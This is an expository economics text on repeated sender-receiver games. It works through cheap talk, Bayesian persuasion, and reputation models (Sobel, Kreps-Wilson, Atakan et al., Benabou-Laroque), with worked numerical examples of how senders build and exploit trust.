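# Building and Exploiting Trust in Repeated Cheap Talk and Bayesian Persuasion

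## The repeated sender–receiver game and three kinds of sender strategy

A sender–receiver game is a model of advice between two parties whose interests differ. One player, the sender, knows a fact that matters to the other, the receiver, and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists have applied the model to brokers and investors, think tanks and lawmakers, sellers and buyers, and central banks that address the public. If the two meet only once, a sender who profits from a favourable message has little reason to tell the truth, so a receiver who understands this will have little reason to listen. If they meet repeatedly, the receiver can compare earlier messages with what turned out to be true. Honest reports build trust, which makes the next favourable message more persuasive, and the sender has to decide when, if ever, to exploit that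 trust by lying.

In cheap talk models, messages have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody, and the receiver cannot verify them when they arrive. In Bayesian persuasion models, the sender first commits to a known rule that links facts to messages, and the receiver can rely on that rule. A sender in a repeated game has no binding rule and can only hope that a good record will earn the receiver's trust instead.

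### One round of the game

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) describes a seller of refurbished smartphones who knows whether a phone has hidden water damage, and a buyer who sees only the listing. A simple version of that trade can serve as the base game throughout. Each round runs as follows.

1. Chance makes the phone good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. This fact is the state.
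2. The seller, who is the sender, observes the state and sends the message "good" or the message "bad".
3. The buyer, who is the receiver, reads the message and either acts, by buying, or does not.
4. The receiver earns 1 for the right choice (buying a good phone or leaving a bad one) and 0 for the wrong one. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver acts, whatever the phone is like.

In the repeated game, the receiver then learns something about the true state, and chance draws a new state for the next round. The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), where the sender is a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies the repeated version and illustrates it with a health agency's warnings about an infectious disease.

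With these payoffs, the receiver buys only if the phone is at least as likely to be good as bad. (At exactly even odds, the receiver is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Without this assumption, the sender would only need to lie very slightly less often.) Without any message, the probability that the phone is good is 0.3, so the receiver does not buy.

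What a message does to that probability follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the sender always reports a good state truthfully, since denying it would only lose a sale, and reports "good" in a bad state with probability ℓ, its lying rate. Then in a share 0.3 of all rounds the message "good" is true, and in a share 0.7ℓ it is false. The receiver's belief that the phone is good, after the message "good", is the true share divided by the total:

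P(good | "good") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7ℓ)

The message "bad" is sent only in the bad state, so the receiver's belief that the state is good falls to 0 after it. The receiver buys after "good" as long as the fraction is at least one half, which requires 0.7ℓ ≤ 0.3, or ℓ ≤ 3/7 (about 0.43). The table shows the results for a receiver who knows the lying rate.

| Lying rate | Share of rounds with message "good" | Belief after "good" | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
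|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 3/7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

The sender's payoff rises with the lying rate up to 3/7, then drops to zero. In the last column, a receiver who faces a lying rate of 3/7 is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a receiver who ignores every message and never buys. The sender therefore gets the whole gain from communication at this rate.

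### Three benchmarks: 0, 0.3 and 0.6

Game theorists predict which row of the table the players will end up in by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. When one player has private information, they add a condition on beliefs. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, lists the three requirements: each message the sender uses must be optimal given how the receiver reacts, each action must be optimal given the receiver's belief, and that belief must follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule. In equilibrium, the receiver can therefore be wrong about a particular phone but is right about how often the sender lies.

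Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither player gains by deviating, because the receiver learns nothing from the messages and the sender can't influence the receiver by changing them.

In the base game, cheap talk gives the sender 0 in every equilibrium. The receiver's beliefs after the messages must average 0.3, so at least one message in use leaves a belief of 0.3 or lower, and the receiver does not buy after it. If another message led to a purchase even occasionally, the sender would switch to it in both states. Therefore, the receiver never buys after any message used in equilibrium.

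A fully honest seller would get 0.3, from selling only the good phones. Full honesty is not an equilibrium of a single round, because if the buyer believed everything, the seller would call the bad phones good too.

A sender who commits to a lying rate of 3/7 earns an average payoff of 0.6 per round. Out of 100 phones, 30 are good and 70 are bad, and the sender calls all the good ones and 30 of the bad ones "good". The receiver hears "good" 60 times and knows that half of those messages are false, but still has no reason to refuse. No other rule does better, because the receiver buys only at beliefs of 0.5 or more, and beliefs average 0.3, so purchases can occur in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent of rounds. By the same argument, for any prior probability μ below one half, the best lying rate is μ/(1 − μ) and the payoff is 2μ, which are the formulas that Mathevet and colleagues use.

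Suppose the sender has announced the 3/7 rule but is not bound by it, and the phone is bad. The rule requires the sender to admit the defect with probability 4/7. Admitting it earns 0, while saying "good" earns 1 if the receiver believes the announcement. The receiver cannot detect a departure from the rule in a single round, because the rule permits some false "good" messages. So the sender lies about every bad phone, hoping to earn 1 per round instead of 0.6. A receiver who foresees this still believes the phone is good with probability 0.3 after hearing "good" and does not buy, so the sender is back to earning 0.

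Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, whatever the state, must get the same payoff from every message it sends in equilibrium. Under the 3/7 rule, "good" yields 1 and "bad" yields 0, so the rule can't be a cheap-talk equilibrium. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, proved that, for almost all preferences over finitely many states and actions, commitment benefits the sender exactly when a committed sender would want to randomize. They also point out that a prosecutor bound to a rule but barred from randomizing would choose full honesty and win 30 percent of cases, which is less than the 60 percent possible with randomization but more than under cheap talk. Randomization also makes a promise harder to check in a repeated game. One exposed lie refutes a promise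 of complete honesty, but it takes a long record to tell a sender who lies three times in seven from one who lies four times in seven.

### What the two founding papers showed in general

Cheap talk yields zero in the base game because the players' interests conflict so sharply. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies milder conflicts. In the standard version of its model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, the receiver wants an action that matches it, and the sender wants an action higher by a fixed bias b. In every equilibrium the sender reveals, in effect, only which interval the state lies in. If the receiver trusted precise reports, the sender would overstate the state. When the state is on the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If all states are equally likely, this makes each interval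 4b longer than the one below it. With a bias of 1/20, for instance, at most three messages are possible: below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, and above 7/15. A smaller bias allows more intervals, so the sender can convey more information when the players' interests are closer. Babbling is an equilibrium whatever the bias.

A sender can sometimes convey information even if its preferences do not depend on the state. In an example by Lipnowski and Ravid, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank earns 1 if the first passes, 2 if the second passes and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker passes a reform only if at least 3/4 confident that it is good. In the think tank's best equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad. This recommendation leaves the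 lawmaker 3/4 confident, and the lawmaker follows it half the time. Both recommendations earn the think tank an average of 1, so it gains nothing by switching between them. Wolitzky calculates that commitment would raise its payoff to 5/3. This approach does not work in the base game, where the sender likes only one action.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solved the committed sender's problem for any finite set of states. They showed that Bayes' rule requires only that the receiver's possible beliefs average to the prior, and that the sender can produce any distribution of beliefs that meets this condition. The sender's payoff from committing to the best rule can be found by plotting its payoff against the receiver's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The curve's height at the prior is that payoff. In the base game, the sender's payoff is 0 for beliefs below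 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

They also proved that no other form of communication between the same two players can give the sender more, so 0.6 is the most the sender can get from a receiver who understands how the sender behaves. The sources they list from which commitment might come in practice include laws that force prosecutors to disclose evidence, public registers of clinical trials, contracts and, informally, reputation.

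### Naive, stationary and adaptive senders

In the repeated game, a strategy specifies what the sender will do after every possible history. We group these strategies into three classes. With a naive strategy, the sender chooses the message with the highest payoff in the current round and ignores the effect on later trust. With a stationary strategy, the sender lies at the same rate in every round, regardless of the history. With an adaptive strategy, the lying rate depends on the history, current trust or the number of rounds left.

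We can compare the strategies using a simple receiver that buys on the message "good" until it discovers a lie, then never buys again. The game lasts ten rounds, and the receiver learns the true state at the end of each.

- The naive sender calls the first bad phone good, makes that sale, and makes no others. Bad phones are common, so it averages only about 1.4 sales in the whole game.
- A stationary sender with a lying rate of 0 sells the good phones and nothing else, 3 on average. A stationary sender with the rate of 3/7, ideal under commitment, manages about 1.9, because this receiver does not forgive a single lie.
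- An adaptive sender can report honestly for nine rounds and lie in the tenth if the phone is bad. It averages 2.7 sales in the first nine rounds and is certain of one in the last, 3.7 in all.

No strategy does better than the last plan against this receiver. A lie gains the sender one sale, but any lie before the final round destroys trust worth at least one later sale.

The ranking depends on the receiver. A receiver who foresaw the plan would ignore the message in round ten. The sender would then have no trust to protect in round nine and would lie, so the receiver would ignore that message too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the sender would earn 0. If a more lenient receiver tolerated false messages as long as about half of all "good" messages proved true, the sender would earn more by lying at a rate near 3/7 than by being completely honest.

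A stationary sender, as defined here, sticks to one lying rate as a policy for the whole game, while a naive sender never looks past the current round. Their lying patterns can be the same, since a naive sender in the base game lies about every bad phone and so has a lying rate of 1 in each round. "Stationary" has another meaning in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. Arcaklioglu and Eksin call a policy "stationary Markov" if the lying rate is a fixed function of the current trust score. Under one such policy, the seller is truthful while the score is below a cutoff and lies once the score reaches it. This policy is adaptive by the definitions used here, because the lying rate changes with trust.

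### Trust as a belief and trust as a score

The word "trust" also covers two different things. In most of the economic literature it is a belief about the sender's type, a fixed hidden trait. The receiver thinks that the sender may be honest by nature, or may be strategic and lie when it pays, and revises the odds by Bayes' rule after each round. Let β be the current probability of the honest type, and let ℓ be the lying rate that the receiver expects of the strategic type. If the phone turns out to be bad and the sender had admitted it, the new probability is

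β′ = β / (β + (1 − β)(1 − ℓ))

Starting from β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.5, one honest admission raises trust to 2/3. The same admission would raise trust to 1 if the receiver expected the strategic type to lie every time, and would leave it at 0.5 if the receiver expected that type never to lie. An honest report therefore builds more trust when a lie seemed more tempting. A discovered lie sends β to 0 permanently, because the honest type never lies. Some models replace the honest type with a different commitment type, which mechanically lies at a fixed rate, and a strategic sender may find it worthwhile to imitate that type.

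Trust can also be a public score, such as the rating that a marketplace displays next to a seller's name. Arcaklioglu and Eksin let the score r move by a fixed rule that does not depend on anyone's expectations. After an honest admission of a bad state, the score becomes (1 − ρ)r + ρ, and after a detected lie it becomes (1 − ρ)r, where ρ sets the speed of adjustment. With ρ = 0.1 and a score of 0.5, an admission raises the score to 0.55 and a detected lie lowers it to 0.45. Unlike a belief that the sender is a perfectly honest type, a score can recover from any lie. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) contains a theorem that its trust variable, which does not follow Bayes' rule, has no one-to-one match with any belief about a fixed type. This is not surprising given how the model updates trust, but it is a reason not to assume that results from one kind of model hold in the other.

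Both kinds of trust have the same effect within a round. In the base game, the receiver acts on "good" if it thinks the lying rate is at most 3/7. If it believes the strategic type always lies, it expects a lying rate of 1 − β, so it acts when β is at least 4/7. If it treats the score r as the sender's honesty rate, it acts when r is at least 4/7. A lie therefore succeeds when trust is at or above 4/7. In both models, good phones don't help a sender reach that threshold, because an honest sender and a liar both call them good, so only bad phones test honesty.

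### What varies from one case to the next

Receivers differ first in how long they stay. A short-run receiver, such as a buyer who needs one phone, acts in one round and does whatever seems best in that round. Mathevet and colleagues explain that a large public behaves the same way even if its members remain, because the institution cannot detect what any one anonymous person does, so nobody gains by holding out to discipline it. A long-lived receiver can pass up a worthwhile purchase today to punish yesterday's lie, which widens the range of possible outcomes. Lipnowski and Ravid cite a 2018 "folk theorem" by Margaria and Smolin for the case where both players are long-lived. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, so the theory predicts rather little.

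The length of the game matters because, as in the ten-round example, a sender who knows which round is the last has a reason to lie in it. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), laboratory subjects played twenty rounds, one of which counted for more than the others. Many theoretical models have no last round. Instead, the sender weights the next round's payoff by a discount factor between 0 and 1, and a patient sender is one whose factor is close to 1.

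These games also differ in what the receiver learns afterwards. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers learned after every round whether the sender had lied. Arcaklioglu and Eksin's platform records a lie only if somebody detects it, so some lies never affect the score. Best and Quigley found in *Persuasion for the long run* that what a sender can achieve depends on whether later receivers see a full public record of messages and states or only a summary of it.

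The cases differ most in how the receiver reasons. In equilibrium theory, the receiver knows the sender's strategy, or at least the strategy of each possible type, and applies Bayes' rule without error. Arcaklioglu and Eksin's buyers take a posted score at face value. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, replace the receiver with an algorithm that learns from past rounds which action to take after each message. Against some such algorithms, a sender who varies its strategy over time can earn significantly more than the best committed sender, so the ceiling of 0.6 depends on how well the receiver understands the sender.

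## A sender who may be a friend or an enemy: Sobel's model of 1985

The sender gains nothing from cheap talk in the base game because the receiver knows what the sender wants. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a receiver who does not know whether the sender is a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who gains what she loses. In each round, the sender reports on a new state, and the receiver makes a decision and then learns whether the report was true. Some decisions matter more than others, so each round also has a stake that multiplies its gains and losses.

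The friend always tells the truth. Morris (1997) points out that Sobel assumes this rather than deriving it. The enemy chooses its reports strategically. Trust is the receiver's belief that she is dealing with the friend.

A single lie permanently reduces trust to zero, since only an enemy would have told it. From then on only babbling is possible because, as Crawford explains in *Deceived while Rational* (2019), any information that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who is now a known opponent.

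An enemy can thus lie only once. The lie does the most damage when trust is high and the stake is large, so the enemy may do better to wait. But waiting also works against the enemy, because every true report helps the receiver. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, restate for political scientists Sobel's conclusion that an enemy has reason to behave like a friend and that a partnership can last until someone exploits it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same order of events as typical of later models of advice, in which the sender builds trust, then exploits it, and is then not trusted at all.

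### The idea's origin in the chain-store game

Three years before Sobel's paper, Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* how a small doubt about a player's type can change that player's behaviour over many rounds. In their example, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one in each market. A competitor earns 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it earns b (between 0 and 1) when the store gives way and b − 1 when the store fights. The store earns 0 if it gives way, −1 if it fights and more than 1 if the competitor stays out.

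The economist Reinhard Selten had pointed out that, in theory, the store does not fight early entrants, though one would expect it to fight them to frighten off later ones. In the last market there is nobody left to frighten, so the store does not fight and the competitor enters. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier market, back to the first, as it did for the phone seller in the ten-round game. Selten called this the chain-store paradox.

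Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store then has a reputation to protect, because giving way once proves that it is ordinary and brings in every later competitor. In their equilibrium, a competitor with n markets left to play (counting its own) stays out if it thinks the probability that the store enjoys fighting is above bⁿ. With b = 1/2 and an initial probability of 1/10, all but the last three competitors stay out, whether there are ten markets or a thousand. When the third-to-last competitor enters, an ordinary store fights with probability 1/3. A fight raises the competitors' belief from 0.10 to 0.25.

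Sobel's enemy is in much the same position as the ordinary store. Telling the truth lowers its current payoff but preserves its reputation, as fighting does for the store, and lying reveals its type, as giving way does. The two players profit from their reputations in different ways, which considerably affects how long each keeps up the pretence.

### A two-round example

The following example simplifies Sobel's model and has only two rounds. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender reports a state, and the receiver guesses any number between 0 and 1. She loses the square of her error multiplied by the stake, and an enemy gains what she loses. The probability that the sender is a friend is initially 0.6. The stake is 1 in the first round and s in the second.

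The solution starts from the last round. Suppose trust in that round is q, with q at least 1/2. An enemy has no reputation left to protect, so it lies. The receiver knows this, so she believes that the report is true with probability q. To minimise her expected squared error, she guesses her probability for state 1, which is q after the report "1" and 1 − q after the report "0". If the sender is an enemy, this guess misses the true state by q, and the enemy gains s·q².

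If the enemy has been caught lying, the receiver ignores its report, guesses 1/2 and loses s/4. An unexposed enemy therefore expects to gain s(q² − 1/4) more in round two than an exposed one.

In round one, let t be the probability that an enemy tells the truth. The receiver believes the first report with probability

c = 0.6 + 0.4t

and moves her guess that far towards it. A lie earns the enemy c² and the truth earns it (1 − c)², so lying gains it c² − (1 − c)² = 2c − 1 immediately. After a true report, Bayes' rule puts trust at 0.6/c. An enemy is willing to randomise between truth and lie only if the immediate gain from lying equals the later loss:

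2c − 1 = s[(0.6/c)² − 1/4]

The left side rises with c and the right side falls, so there is at most one solution. With equal stakes (s = 1), the solution is c = 0.721, and both sides equal 0.442. The enemy then tells the truth with probability (0.721 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 30 percent. With s = 3, the solution is c = 0.858, both sides equal 0.716, and the enemy tells the truth about 65 percent of the time.

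The enemy randomises only when s is between about 0.27 and 9.1. If the enemy always told the truth in round one, c would be 1, and a lie would bring a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.11s. The loss is larger once s exceeds 1/0.11, about 9.1, so the enemy is then always truthful in round one. If the enemy always lied in round one, c would be 0.6, the gain would be 0.2 and the loss 0.75s. The enemy therefore always lies in round one when the second stake is less than about 27 percent of the first.

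| Second stake, as a multiple of the first | Enemy truthful in round one | Receiver's belief in the first report | Trust after a true report | Receiver's average loss per unit of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.212 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.218 |

Without reports, the receiver would guess 1/2 every time and lose 0.25 per unit of stake. She therefore gains from listening in all four cases, even though she knows the sender may be an enemy.

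With equal stakes, an enemy must randomise in round one, because the receiver cannot correctly expect it always to tell the truth or always to lie. Suppose she expected the truth from both types. She would follow the first report completely, so an enemy would lie, getting 1 immediately and 0.25 afterwards rather than only 0.36 by waiting until round two. Now suppose she expected every enemy to lie in round one. A true report would convince her that the sender was a friend, so an enemy would tell the truth, getting 0.16 and then 1 rather than 0.36 and then 0.25.

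When the stakes are equal, the enemy gets 0.77 under the mixture whether it lies in the first round (the naive strategy) or builds trust and lies in the second (the adaptive strategy). Honesty in both rounds would yield only about 0.11. The adaptive strategy does better when the second stake is large. With s = 20, lying at once yields 6, honesty in both rounds yields 3.2, and honesty followed by a lie yields 7.2.

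The threshold of 9.1 depends heavily on initial trust. For a prior p above one half, it is 1/(p² − 1/4), so an enemy whom the receiver thinks 90 percent likely to be a friend will tell the truth in round one if the second stake is about 1.8 times the first. For a prior of one half or lower, no second stake is large enough to make the enemy truthful for certain, because if both types told the truth in round one, trust would not rise and the receiver would have no reason to follow the report in round two.

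### The effect of a known last round

The players know which round is the last. If the receiver also knew that the sender was an enemy, the sender's reports would be worthless in every round, as in Selten's argument. Uncertainty about the sender's type prevents this, because a true report in an early round can affect what the receiver believes later.

Salonen and Wiberg work through a five-round case closely modelled on Kreps and Wilson's. A board appoints a chairperson for one term at a time. It can choose a safe but mediocre candidate, or a more effective one who it thinks has only a 1/3 chance of sharing its policy aims. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. With five terms to fill, it appoints the effective one, who follows the board's policy for three terms even if privately opposed to it. An opposed candidate follows the policy with probability 1/2 in the fourth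 term and, if appointed again, abandons it in the fifth.

Such a candidate earns 2 for each term of good behaviour in office, but only 1 for pursuing a private agenda out of office. The chain store profits from every competitor that stays away. Both benefit from a good reputation in every round it lasts, but Sobel's enemy benefits from trust only when it lies. In the two-round example, an enemy that tells the truth earns (1 − c)², less than the 1/4 it would get after exposure.

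Extra rounds therefore do little to keep the enemy honest if all the stakes are equal. In the example, adding a third equal round raises the chance that the enemy's first report is true from 30 to 33 percent, and further rounds do not raise it any more. An enemy that told the truth in the first round does so again in the second with a probability of only 14 percent. By the third round, trust in a sender that has always told the truth is 0.97, and an enemy that has not yet lied is certain to lie and expose itself, however long the game.

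A larger stake in a later round does what extra rounds cannot. Suppose n rounds with a stake of 1 come before one key round with a stake of s. An enemy that tells the truth until the key round and then lies earns 0.36s. One that lies in the first round earns 1 from the lie, then 1/4 in each of the remaining ordinary rounds and s/4 in the key round. Waiting is better if

0.11s ≥ 1 + (n − 1)/4

With one ordinary round, s must be at least 9.1, as before. With five, it must be at least 18.2, because the enemy gives up more by staying honest for longer. Trust stays at 0.6 throughout the honest phase because the receiver expects both friend and enemy to tell the truth. In this case, a long record of accurate reports on minor matters is no evidence of what the sender will do when the stakes are high.

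### Letting the stakes start small

In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) worked out when a player who has to decide whether to trust another, and who can choose how much is at risk in each round, should begin with small stakes and let them grow. Their model reverses the roles in Sobel's. The receiver has the hidden motive, and the sender, whose preferences are known, has to decide whether to share information. In one of their examples, a manufacturer recommends retail prices to a shop whose aims may differ from its own.

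The state is again 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender wants the receiver's action to match the state. The receiver may want this too, or may be biased and want the action to exceed the state by b. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that player prefers, multiplied by the stake. After each round the sender sees what the receiver did.

A sender who expects an upward bias has a reason to report 0 when the state is 1, to pull the action down. Atakan and colleagues show that the sender is willing to tell the truth in a single round only if the probability of a biased action is at most 1/(2b). When b exceeds 1/2, a receiver who has revealed a bias will therefore get no further information. A biased receiver can thus have a reason to do what the sender wants for a while, to keep getting information.

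Consider two rounds. Taking the unbiased action in the first costs a biased receiver b² times the first stake. Taking the biased action costs her the information in the second round, which is worth 1/4 of the second stake. She is indifferent if

second stake = 4b² × first stake

The same factor applies from each round to the next in a longer relationship, so with b = 1 the stakes should quadruple every round. With a larger bias, the stakes should start smaller and grow faster, because the future has to outweigh a greater temptation.

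For example, suppose b = 1 and there is a 60 percent chance that the receiver is biased. If the sender splits the total stake equally between two rounds, a biased receiver takes the biased action immediately. The sender foresees this, reveals nothing in round one, and loses 0.80 on average. If the sender instead puts one fifth of the stake in the first round and four fifths in the second, a biased receiver takes the unbiased action in round one with probability 2/3. This probability is high enough for the sender to tell the truth in round one, and again in round two if the receiver took the unbiased action. The sender's average loss falls to 0.56.

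Good behaviour can last longer when there are more rounds. Atakan and colleagues give an example with ten rounds, b = 1 and a 90 percent chance of bias. A biased receiver does what the sender wants for six rounds and first risks exposure in the seventh. About three quarters of the total stake lies in the final round.

This result requires several conditions. The bias must be larger than 1/2. With a smaller bias, the factor 4b² is below 1, so the sender's preferred stakes shrink over time, and the threat to stop sharing information is less believable. The receiver's initial reputation must be bad enough for both players to prefer the same arrangement, which in the two-round case means that the probability of bias must exceed 1/(2b). With a better reputation, the receiver would want an even smaller first stake than the sender would. The players must also be able to divide the total stake freely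 and lose nothing from delay. Atakan and colleagues consider only equilibria in which past play matters through the receiver's reputation, and among these they select the one that is best for both players. They set aside the game's many other equilibria, including babbling.

They note that Sobel's own paper models loans that grow over time, so the same principle can work when the hidden motive is on the other side. But growing stakes barely help the receiver in the two-round friend-or-enemy example. If she could divide a fixed total stake between the rounds, she would do best to make the second stake about a third larger than the first, which would reduce her average loss only from 0.186 to 0.185. An even larger second stake would make the enemy more truthful at first but leave her worse off, because it would move the lie to a round where it harms her more. Gradual growth achieves more in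 the model of Atakan and colleagues because it restores communication that would otherwise fail in the first round, whereas Sobel's friend communicates truthfully in any case.

Cabral (2002), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, gives a different reason to start small. A borrower can run off with a loan and approach a new lender who has not heard about it. If every lender gives newcomers only small loans for a time, a cheat has to go through that period again, which deters cheating even though lenders can't recognise the culprit. This works only if borrowers are patient enough to value the larger loans that come later. Sobel's enemy can't start over like this, because the receiver remembers its lie and it can't return under another name.

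### What the model assumes

In Sobel's model, the receiver always learns whether a report was true, and only an enemy sends a false one. If a friend could make an honest mistake, one false report would lower trust without destroying it, and an enemy could pass off some lies as errors. In the two-round example, the enemy gives up a gain of 2c − 1 in the first round only because a lie is certain to expose it. If some lies went undetected, the second-round stake would have to be larger for the enemy to give up that gain.

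The receiver also has to reason perfectly. She must know the probability of a friend, the enemy's payoffs and the stakes in all future rounds, and work out from these exactly how often an enemy would lie. With equal stakes, she moves her first guess 72 percent of the way towards the report. If she simply believed the report, she would lose the full stake to a lie, and the enemy would have no reason to wait before lying. Crawford objects that equilibrium theory requires the players' beliefs about one another to agree, as well as sensible individual decisions. He points out that deception often succeeds in practice, even between declared opponents.

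The receiver's task is hardest in the key round, after a run of true reports. In the example with five ordinary rounds, she must remember that an enemy would have sent the same reports and keep her trust at 0.6. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, most human receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious at that point.

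## Financial advisers whose lies look like mistakes: Bénabou and Laroque's model of 1992

Sobel's enemy can lie only once because the receiver knows that a friend never sends a false report. But honest financial advisers are often wrong, so investors who lose money on a recommendation can't tell whether the adviser misled them or misjudged the company. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Bénabou and Laroque (1992) extended Sobel's model to insiders and market "gurus" whose private information is good but imperfect. They concluded that such people can manipulate prices repeatedly and that the public never fully exposes them.

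As in Sobel's model, the adviser may be honest, in which case it always reports what it has learned. An opportunistic adviser trades on its own account and is willing to mislead the market for profit. The adviser's reputation is investors' belief that it is honest.

### How a false report makes money

Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, uses the same market and describes the scheme step by step. An adviser who learns good news about a company first sells the shares short, then announces bad news. The price falls, and the adviser closes the short position at a profit. The adviser then uses the proceeds to buy shares at the low price, and profits again when the good news comes out.

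A simplified version shows how much the second step is worth. The asset will turn out to be worth 1 or 0, with equal probability, and the adviser's private signal is right 80 percent of the time. After the announcement, the price moves to what investors expect the asset to be worth, and the adviser buys or sells one share. Let c be the probability, in the investors' eyes, that the announcement matches the signal. If the signal is favourable, the adviser values the share at 0.8 and has two options:

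- An honest announcement moves the price to 0.2 + 0.6c, so buying a share gains the adviser 0.6(1 − c).
- A false announcement moves the price to 0.8 − 0.6c, so buying a share gains it 0.6c.

With c = 0.9, the adviser earns 0.06 by being honest and 0.54 by lying. If investors believed it completely, it would earn nothing from an honest report, because the price would already be 0.8. The phone seller in the base game wants the buyer to know the truth when the phone is good, but this adviser, as Mathevet and colleagues point out, always gains in the short run by giving investors the opposite impression to the one its signal supports.

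As in the base game, investors would ignore a single announcement from an adviser they knew to be opportunistic. The price would then stay at 0.5, and the adviser would earn 0.3 by trading on its signal.

### What a wrong call does to a reputation

Suppose an opportunistic adviser always reverses its signal, so it is wrong 80 percent of the time, while an honest adviser is wrong 20 percent of the time. Since the opportunist is four times as likely to make a wrong call, Bayes' rule divides the odds that the adviser is honest by four after each wrong call. A reputation of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. A wrong call reduces them to 2.25 to 1, a reputation of about 0.69. A right call would then multiply the odds by four and restore the reputation to 0.90.

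The odds move less if the opportunist lies only sometimes, because its record looks more like an honest adviser's. An opportunist that reverses half its signals is right half the time. A wrong call multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the reputation falls from 0.90 to 0.78. If the next call is right, the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the reputation rises only to 0.85.

The table compares three values of the lying rate, which is the probability that the opportunist reverses its signal. Investors know this rate but not the adviser's type. The last two columns show how long an opportunist can typically continue before the odds that the adviser is honest fall to a tenth of their starting value.

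| Lying rate | Right calls | Reputation after one wrong call, from 0.90 | Calls until the odds fall tenfold | Lies told by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.69 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.78 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.87 | 220 | 22 |

An adviser that lies only occasionally can therefore tell many more lies in total for the same loss of reputation. It has to wait longer for the profits, so this suits only a patient adviser.

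### When the adviser lies

A lie brings an extra profit of 0.6(2c − 1) today. It also lowers the chance of a right call from 80 to 20 percent, so the adviser is 60 percentage points more likely to end up with the lower of two reputations.

Two rounds are enough to see how the adviser balances these effects. In the last round, an adviser with a reputation β above one half always lies and earns 0.6β. With a lower reputation, investors ignore it and it earns 0.3. Let v(β) be the larger of β and 1/2, and let the second round's stake be s times the first. If β₊ and β₋ are the reputations after a right and a wrong call in the first round, the adviser is indifferent between truth and lying when

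2c − 1 = 0.6s[v(β₊) − v(β₋)]

If the left side is larger even when investors expect only lies from an opportunist, the adviser always lies. The next table gives the solutions for s = 3.

| Reputation at the start | Opportunist's lying rate in round one | Investors' belief that the report matches the signal | Reputation after a right call | Reputation after a wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
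| 0.3 | 71% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 68% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

In the first two rows, the opportunist lies just often enough to cancel out the information in an honest adviser's reports, so investors ignore the announcement. In the middle rows, it lies only about two thirds of the time, because a correct call would make its next lie considerably more profitable. Above a reputation of about 0.84, it always lies, because investors believe it readily and will still think it more likely honest than not after a wrong call.

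Bénabou and Laroque study a long-running game and consider only equilibria in which behaviour depends on the past only through the adviser's current reputation. According to Mathevet and colleagues, there is exactly one such equilibrium in which the adviser's payoff rises continuously with its reputation. This is enough to show that the results at both ends of the table change little in the long game. When the adviser's reputation is near 1, a single call hardly changes it (a wrong one lowers 0.999 to 0.996), so the adviser takes the large immediate profit and lies every time. Near 0, a single call also hardly changes it, so the adviser would lie whenever investors gave its reports any weight. Investors therefore give the reports almost no weight, and the adviser lies about half the time. The equilibrium strategy is adaptive, though an adviser with a very high reputation behaves exactly like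 a naive one.

The restraint on lying is weaker when the adviser's information is poorer. With equal stakes and an initial reputation of 0.6, an opportunist lies in the first round 78 percent of the time if its signal is perfect, 88 percent if the signal is 90 percent accurate, and 99 percent if it is 80 percent accurate. When the signal is noisy, some lies turn out to be right by luck, and a correct call is weaker evidence of honesty.

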